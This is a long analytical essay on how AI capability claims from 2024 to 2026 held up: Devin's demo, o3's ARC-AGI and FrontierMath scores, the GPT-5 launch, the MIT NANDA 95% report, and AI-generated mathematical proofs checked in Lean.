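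Neither would help if the company had picked an easy task. In the Devin video, the words "road damage" are visible in Upwork's search box, which suggests that Cognition had searched for a particular kind of job, as the AI researcher Devansh pointed out to 80 Level's readers. Choosing a good example is normal in advertising, but one success on a job the seller chose is weak evidence of how the product will do on the next job, just as one good tweet was weak evidence of what GPT-3 could do. A company can avoid this problem by letting someone else choose the tasks, or by drawing them at random as Cognition did for SWE-bench.

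People can also give a system help that the audience doesn't see. Chen's hint about the game is a minor case, and the worked examples in the cup game are a larger one. In Devin's case, people found the job, read the client's request and decided which part to give Devin. Understanding what the client wants can be the hardest part of freelance work. To judge how much a system did by itself, viewers need to see everything people gave it, including corrections.

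### Coding agents in 2026

By November 2025 Cognition was reporting that customers had accepted 67% of the changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year earlier. Some of that rise may have come from customers learning which tasks to give Devin, as the developer at Liquid AI had done.

Cognition has since built a harder test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which measured whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's code. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and set the standards for each. In one task, a model had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaved correctly, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could have split the warning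 in two.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The best score Anthropic reported in November was 49.1%, for its new model Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores do not measure the share of solutions that a maintainer would accept. In the first version, a solution that broke any essential requirement scored zero, and the others earned up to 100% for quality. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the same rule in the next version. If version 2.0 keeps this rule, the share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as the average score, so about half or more of Fable 5.2's attempts met the maintainers' essential requirements. Cognition, which sells coding agents, keeps the tasks private. This protects the test from contamination but makes it hard for outsiders to check.

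The idea behind Devin has held up well. Agents now do work that Devin could not do in 2024, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work for days on loosely defined engineering problems. The Remote Labor Index tests the Upwork claim directly by giving agents real freelance projects and judging their work against a professional's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. This score does not measure how much such agents add to programmers' useful output.

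These results don't show what Devin had done by March 2024. Cognition said that Devin had already completed freelance jobs, not just that an agent would one day do so, and offered as proof a video that never showed the client's instructions.

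## From o3 to GPT-5: high expectations and disappointment, 2024–2025

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported, in a story republished by NDTV, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller returns from their costly efforts to build better models. According to Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit*, OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over its predecessor than GPT-4 was over GPT-3. The Information reported that some OpenAI researchers saw no improvement in certain areas, such as coding. Three people with knowledge of Google's work told Bloomberg that the next version of Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations. Anthropic was running late with Claude 3.5 Opus.

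Companies were struggling to find new high-quality human writing to train on, and two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's poor coding partly on a shortage of code. In 2020, Gwern Branwen had listed a lack of suitable text as one way scaling might fail. The scaling law had also always implied diminishing returns. A company that relies on size alone must spend several times as much on each new model, and at some point a modest improvement is no longer worth the money.

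The reports relied on unnamed insiders describing models that outsiders could not test. But they covered three rival companies, and OpenAI's later behaviour was consistent with them, since it released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 and two other models for the name GPT-5 and decided that none of them was good enough.

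Commentators disagreed about what the slowdown meant. Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end". Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* accepted that bigger models were bringing smaller gains, but suggested that this might matter less than readers would expect. Platformer was right, because developers had already found another way to improve their models.

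### Models that reason before answering

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, however hard the question is. A reasoning model writes out its working first, sometimes over many thousands of tokens, and can build each step on the ones before.

To train such a model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This teaches it to divide a problem into parts, check its results and start again when something goes wrong. Developers could now improve results by using more computing power when the model answered, as well as when they trained it.

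The method brought large gains in subjects with checkable answers. In December, OpenAI presented scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. According to notes by the programmer Simon Willison, the preview of o1 scored 56.7%, the finished version 83.3%, and o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, 96.7%. Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had also produced reasoning models by then. So the November reports could be right about larger models and still be a poor guide to later progress.

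### o3 and ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, less than four weeks after Sparks's article. The most surprising result was on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of François Chollet's benchmark.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has two attempts. An easy rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. Every task has a different rule, so memorising the answers to old tasks is little help. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people who took one of the hidden sets of tasks scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 had scored 0%, and in 2024 GPT-4o was still at 5%.

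ARC Prize ran o3 on 100 tasks that it had not published, at two levels of computing power that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts sampled per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per task | $27 | $4,560 |

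Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra computing went into more attempts, not longer ones. Using about 170 times as much computing raised the score by 12 percentage points. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

The dollar figures are rough because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. ARC Prize first estimated that the smaller setting cost $6,677 on a separate set of 400 public tasks (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). In March 2025, ARC Prize adopted the price of another OpenAI model, which raised its estimate tenfold. At that price, even the smaller run in the table would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. The table uses a much lower price that ARC Prize adopted in December 2025.

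OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since ARC Prize publishes those tasks to teach the format and the basic ideas. But it makes the comparison with GPT-4o's 5% less fair, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the training. o3's score was also much more remarkable for a language model than for AI in general, because specially built systems were doing well on this type of puzzle too. A combination of entries to ARC Prize's competition that each used little computing power could score 81% on another hidden set.

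Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough but did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person could score over 95%. He also inferred that training bigger versions of the older models would not have produced o3's result, and that further progress would depend on new ideas.

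### Altman's statements in January 2025

Two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI, as it had traditionally understood the term. He had also tweeted a six-word story, "Near the singularity; unclear which side", referring to the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. On 20 January he complained on Twitter that "hype is out of control again" and said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) suggested that Altman's own tweets had contributed to the hype.

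A company can know how to build something before building it, so the statements are consistent. But Altman's claim to know how to build AGI was hype when he made it. The best public evidence for it was o3's test scores, and the designer of the most impressive of those tests thought AGI would need new ideas. By August Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term".

### Who paid for FrontierMath

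The o3 announcement also included a striking score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI had introduced that November. Mathematicians had written new problems for it and kept them unpublished, so models could not have trained on them. Earlier models solved under 2%. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said that o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer.

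In January a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI also had the solutions. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to name the company publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But its contract had always allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

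Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, apologised. He said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and had never seen a separate "hold-out" set kept for checking its results. In a fuller statement, Epoch AI explained that it was still finalising this set of 50 problems, so nobody had used it to check the December score. Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" and said it was designed to make the company look closer to AGI than it was.

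No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a company that has the answers to a test should say so when it announces its score, and viewers could not have known on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had them.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025, OpenAI publicly released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that he considered the released model AGI, judging mainly by how well it answered his questions.

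*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting on the same set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. At its high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but they tended to be the easier ones. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored under 3%, far below even Chollet's pessimistic estimate. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus compared its ARC-AGI-1 results with those an MIT lab had already achieved in November.

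The December scores were genuine, but they came from a system that customers never received. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model with less computing power available to it. OpenAI had also adapted it for conversation and had not trained it directly on ARC tasks. Because these changes came together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall in scores.

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI tested the released model on FrontierMath and found that it solved about 10% of the problems. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* pointed out that this did not mean OpenAI had lied, because its December results had also included a lower-bound score. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better harness. The two tests also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. Chen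 had mentioned the "aggressive" settings when he gave the 25% figure, but people who repeated it often left them out.

### The GPT-5 launch

Altman did a lot to raise expectations for GPT-5. In the summer of 2025, he said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that testing it had made him nervous, and he compared the work to the Manhattan Project, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5*. He said he had given the model an emailed question he could not answer himself, and it answered immediately. "I felt useless relative to the AI," Storyboard18 quoted him as saying. Listeners couldn't judge the story without seeing the question and the answer. The day before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*, without explanation, Asianet Newsable reported.

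OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and called it "a significant leap in intelligence" (quoted in PPC Land). Altman told journalists that using it was like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" and that it was a "significant step" towards AGI (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). OpenAI's evidence included record scores in mathematics, coding and health, and a comparison with its own earlier models on tasks from more than 40 occupations. These results were good evidence that GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model, but they did not show that it could match someone with a doctorate in every subject.

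The GPT-5 launch broadcast included bar charts with obvious errors. FlowingData (2025) pointed out that in one, the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8% and shorter than the bar for 52.8%. In another, on how often models deceive people, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. Altman called the errors a "mega chart screwup". According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*, he explained that staff had got the bars wrong on one slide and the numbers wrong on another.

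A more serious problem was how ChatGPT chose which model to use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a "router" that decides between them. Users no longer had to choose from a confusing menu, but they couldn't easily tell which model had answered. Someone who had been choosing o3 for difficult work might now get a reply from a weaker model under the name GPT-5. Anand Chowdhary, a software entrepreneur, said the router felt like magic when it worked and broken when it didn't (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

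OpenAI had also removed the older models without warning. Many users were upset to lose GPT-4o, which some treated as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, raised their usage limits for the reasoning models, and said it had fixed faults in the router.

A week after the launch, Altman admitted to reporters over dinner that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". He said that OpenAI had not considered how attached some people were to particular models. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* also reports his claim that OpenAI's API revenue had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch, even as some customers complained loudly.

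### Why the step looked small

William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told Goldman that each model from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump but that "four to five was not noticeably better". Most people, however, were comparing GPT-5 with the best models of the previous few months rather than with GPT-4. After releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, and its rivals had released many models of their own.

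The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, judged that GPT-5 was among the best models in most respects but not a large advance on OpenAI's recent models. It added that nobody should have expected one. If OpenAI had gone straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, people would have seen more than two years of progress at once.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* tried to compare GPT-4 and GPT-5 directly. On a combined score from several leading benchmarks, GPT-4 got 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 got 69. GPT-5 could take in 400,000 tokens at a time, against 33,000 for the larger version of GPT-4, and cost less than a tenth as much per token.

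New Scientist had reported that the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller on many benchmarks than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its reporter gave Obsolete the examples of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. The table adds SWE-bench Verified, a selection of the real software problems on which Cognition had tested Devin.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
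|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | not available | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |

The HumanEval score rose by 67 points with GPT-4 and by only 26 points after that, but only 33 points were left to gain. The share of problems the model got wrong still fell from 33% to under 7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which was still hard in 2025, the score rose more than twentyfold.

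Such comparisons can also exaggerate progress. Epoch AI found dramatic gains from both GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it had looked for well-known benchmarks on which the older model struggled. When people introduce a benchmark because current models fail it, the next model has plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI acknowledged that its choice of tests was subjective. It also cited METR's estimates of time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If six releases had shared that 25-fold gain equally, each would have had a time horizon only about 1.7 times as long as the one before.

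Many users had also never seen what the newer models could do. *ARC Prize 2025* cites Altman's figure that only about 7% of people on ChatGPT's free plan had used its reasoning mode. The biggest improvements were in mathematics and programming, so someone who used ChatGPT to write emails would hardly notice them.

### Had progress stalled?

After GPT-5 launched, the New Yorker asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Some forecasters pushed back their predicted dates for AGI. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote two days after the launch that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

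There was some evidence for a slowdown. The computer scientist David Bader thought improvements were becoming less dramatic than in the first few releases, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that the capacity of single models had been levelling off over the past year, and argued that limits on chip memory meant the next model could not be ten times bigger. These views were consistent with the reports about Orion. Altman's claim that the scaling laws "absolutely" still held did not refute them, because those laws predict that each further gain will take more resources.

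But slower gains from size did not necessarily mean slower progress overall. Even the released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o had scored 5% the year before, and about 10% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved under 2%. Judging the field only by the step from o3 to GPT-5 meant looking at four months of work by one company. The evidence available in August 2025 supported the criticism that Altman had oversold GPT-5, but not the conclusion that AI had stopped improving.

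The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying that it made sense for people to focus more on applications and less on abstract ideas such as AGI. Brundage told Obsolete that the newspaper had cut his next point, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The omission resembled the selective quotation of GPT-3's best and worst outputs. The newspaper later changed the article.

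### The report that 95% of projects brought no return

Later that month, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report on business use of AI, seemed to confirm the pessimism. It said that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". The 95% figure alarmed investors, and people often cited it as proof that AI did not work.

NANDA's researchers worked from January to June 2025. According to Virtualization Review (2025), they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. An early account in Fortune (2025) gave a different sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees. Neither sample was random. People who attend AI conferences or agree to an interview may have unusual experiences with AI, and public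 announcements cover only the projects that companies choose to publicise.

The sample was also small for such a precise figure. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, only two or three succeeded. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 16%.

It was also unclear what the 5% had achieved. NANDA's headline was about organisations with no return. But its summary, in a sentence that University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace* reproduces, also says that 5% of individual pilot projects were "extracting millions". Fortune described the successful projects as those that rapidly increased revenue. A project that saved a company $50,000 a year would fail the last two standards but not the first. A company might also benefit from a project without being able to find the gain in its accounts, especially within a few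 months.

The 95% figure did not count any time employees saved by using personal chatbot accounts for work. Fortune (2025) reported from the same study that staff at more than 90% of companies used such accounts, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions.

NANDA develops technical standards that let AI agents work together, so it stood to benefit if companies concluded that existing tools were inadequate. Another article in Fortune (2025) raised this conflict of interest but found no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. NANDA thought most projects failed because companies had not built tools that adapted to their work, not because the models lacked intelligence. The study is reasonable evidence that many early projects had disappointed their owners, but it provides very little evidence about whether the models had stopped improving.

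### The following year

The models continued to improve quickly. Tier 4 is a particularly difficult section of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-5 Pro, the most powerful version of GPT-5, scored 13% on it in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026.

Part of this rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems and that scores rose after Epoch AI fixed them. o3's scores of 25% and 10% were therefore probably both too low. But the corrections cannot explain most of the later gain. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and GPT-5 Pro had solved every one of them correctly, its corrected score would have been only 55%.

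Models soon made progress on ARC-AGI-2 too. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on it, at $0.81 per task. A harness that made the model check and refine its answers raised the score to 54%, at $31 per task. ARC Prize suspected that some of the improvement came from familiarity with the format. In its written reasoning, a version of Gemini 3 had correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize has since moved on to testing models with interactive games.

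Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 Pro scored 150 in October 2025. By June 2026, Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had the same score, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 166. In September 2026, Epoch AI introduced a version of FrontierMath made up of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved.

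## Claims that language models solved open problems in mathematics, 2025–2026

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 launched, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that it had made progress on 11 others and that all the problems had been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some minor and some famous.

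Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website erdosproblems.com, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reported. On his site, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions to the ten problems in papers that Bloom had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

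The claim had grown as OpenAI's staff and others repeated it. Sébastien Bubeck, who co-wrote the "Sparks of AGI" paper, had first posted that the model found solutions, which could mean either discovering them or looking them up. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote, accurately, that the problems were "listed as open", and Weil changed this to "previously unsolved".

The search itself was useful because papers on such problems are scattered and often use different terms for the same thing, so a specialist can easily miss one. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saw tedious work of this kind as AI's most immediate use in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

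Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the false claim about GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Olson was right that the claim was false, but the mistake was poor evidence of what GPT-5's successors would do.

### From minor problems to famous ones

AI systems were solving minor Erdős problems before the end of 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help, using techniques from an unexpected part of the field. In 2026, Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, thought the model's solution belonged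 in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a much better-known Erdős conjecture, from 1946, about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found arrangements with slightly more, but conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, no arrangement could have n^(1+δ) pairs once n was large enough. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot.

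Within a week, human researchers had adapted the result's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reported that a November study in the journal PNAS showed a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, could reproduce the result by itself in eight attempts.

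When OpenAI announced its ten solutions in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the problems it tried. Selection matters less here than it did for the GPT-3 tweets, because a proof is valid however many attempts it took. But predicting how the model would do on the next problem requires knowing about the failures too.

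OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had tried about 4,000 problems and solved at least 372, or 9%, using an average of about three hours' computing per solution. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the work used a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". OpenAI did not publish the list of problems its agents failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so outsiders could not tell which kinds were too hard. In December 2025, ten months before OpenAI's report, Tao had told Live Science that AI would sweep through conjectures by the thousand "in the next few years".

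The same model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. That month OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The researcher Sophie Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

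Laboratories choose which successes to announce, so a list compiled by someone else is a better guide to the scale of the change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Mentions measure how well known a problem is rather than how hard it is, but a laboratory cannot easily influence them.

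djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This would make the results less impressive, since one counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

### The speed limit for multiplying matrices

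A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance to draw graphics or run language models. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. The method taught in school calculates each entry as a sum of n products, so it takes n³ multiplications, or eight for 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes only seven, by sharing calculations between entries.

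Strassen's method saves more multiplications as the matrices get larger. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 blocks, so the method works at both levels and takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has ten such levels. For that size, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives totals of about 1.07 billion multiplications (8^10) for the school method and 282 million (7^10) for Strassen's.

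For n × n matrices, Strassen's method takes about n^2.807 multiplications. Researchers use ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach, and by 2024 they had shown that ω is at most about 2.371. It cannot be below 2, because the product has n² entries. Many expected ω to be exactly 2.

In October, OpenAI's model produced matrix multiplication methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November, OpenAI published the model's proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Such a proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any limit above 2 than by the number itself.

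The proof goes through a problem that seems to have nothing to do with matrices, which is checking whether a list contains any repeats:

1. One way to check a list is to sort it, which puts equal items side by side, and then compare neighbours. The proof starts with a network of wires and junctions that does this. Each junction handles at most three bits.
2. Suppose someone could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. That would provide algebraic identities for compressing many of these networks, each with its own list, into one. The lists would share table lookups, and the wires would meet at fewer junctions.
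3. Repeating the compression would eventually produce a network smaller than the minimum size for the job, which the paper establishes separately.
4. Such a network is impossible, so the multiplication method is impossible too.

Physicists use the same kind of argument when they reject a design for an engine because it would allow perpetual motion.

The paper also gives a minimum of n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n × n matrices, not counting additions. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this is about 3 million, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. According to Zvi, nobody has yet found a case in which the October methods are faster in practice.

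The minimum in step 3 may be the more important discovery. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that it implies that a circuit checking a list of n items needs at least n(log n)^a logic gates, where a is a positive constant, so the circuit has to grow faster than the list. For general circuits and comparable problems, researchers had only proved minimums that grow in proportion to the input, and Williams described the subject as essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reported that Zamir thought the result might outweigh everything OpenAI's models had solved before. OpenAI had apparently published a major result without noticing, thirteen months after Weil announced ten solutions that GPT-5 had only looked up.

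### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

Referees might need months to read a long proof and could still miss a mistake. With Lean, an outsider can download the code and run the check, then read only the statement of the theorem to see what the code proves. For the ten August results, OpenAI listed twelve main statements and the axioms behind each, so a sceptic had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, as noze points out. No similar check was possible for the eight essays behind the Guardian article or the video of Devin.

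The October release shows why Lean checks matter. Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, none of which had a Lean proof. Lean can also help when two claims conflict. In September, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun announced a proof that the matrix exponent is 2, which conflicts with OpenAI's proof. At least one of them must be wrong, and OpenAI's has passed Lean's check.

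Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement. In the matrix paper, the Lean proof covers the exponent of 9/4. Early reports said that it covered only methods without division, but Kasanmascheff's account says that it also covers methods with division. The formal proof does not cover the minimum for each size of matrix. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the minimum for list-checking circuits is also at least partly outside the formal proof.

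A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes work does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem therefore seems to be proved, but the code might not verify the argument in the paper.

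A theorem can also be true but fall short of its publicity. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

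Many reports called this half of a Millennium Prize problem, with the other half being a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He quoted the official description of the problem, which excludes existence proofs of this kind unless they also establish further properties, such as the mass gap. This requirement is a good reason to avoid the phrase "half of the problem", but it doesn't affect the theorem OpenAI's model proved.

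### Who deserves the credit

A Lean check does not show where a proof's ideas came from. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told The Economist that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". The committee members Douglas, Gross and their colleagues complained in their assessment, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

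OpenAI has said it will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. It has left the groups of experts who explain the results to make sure that earlier researchers get credit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. This is generous in one way, but it gives other people the laborious job of tracing the sources of proofs they did not write. For Yang–Mills, nobody outside the committee could begin until late November, when it released the full text after criticism.

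Unpublished work causes more bitter disputes. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might have drawn on his unpublished research. OpenAI denied this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Mathematicians have begun to use Lean code as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly, according to Computational Complexity (2026).

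Anthropic faced a similar complaint in biology. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

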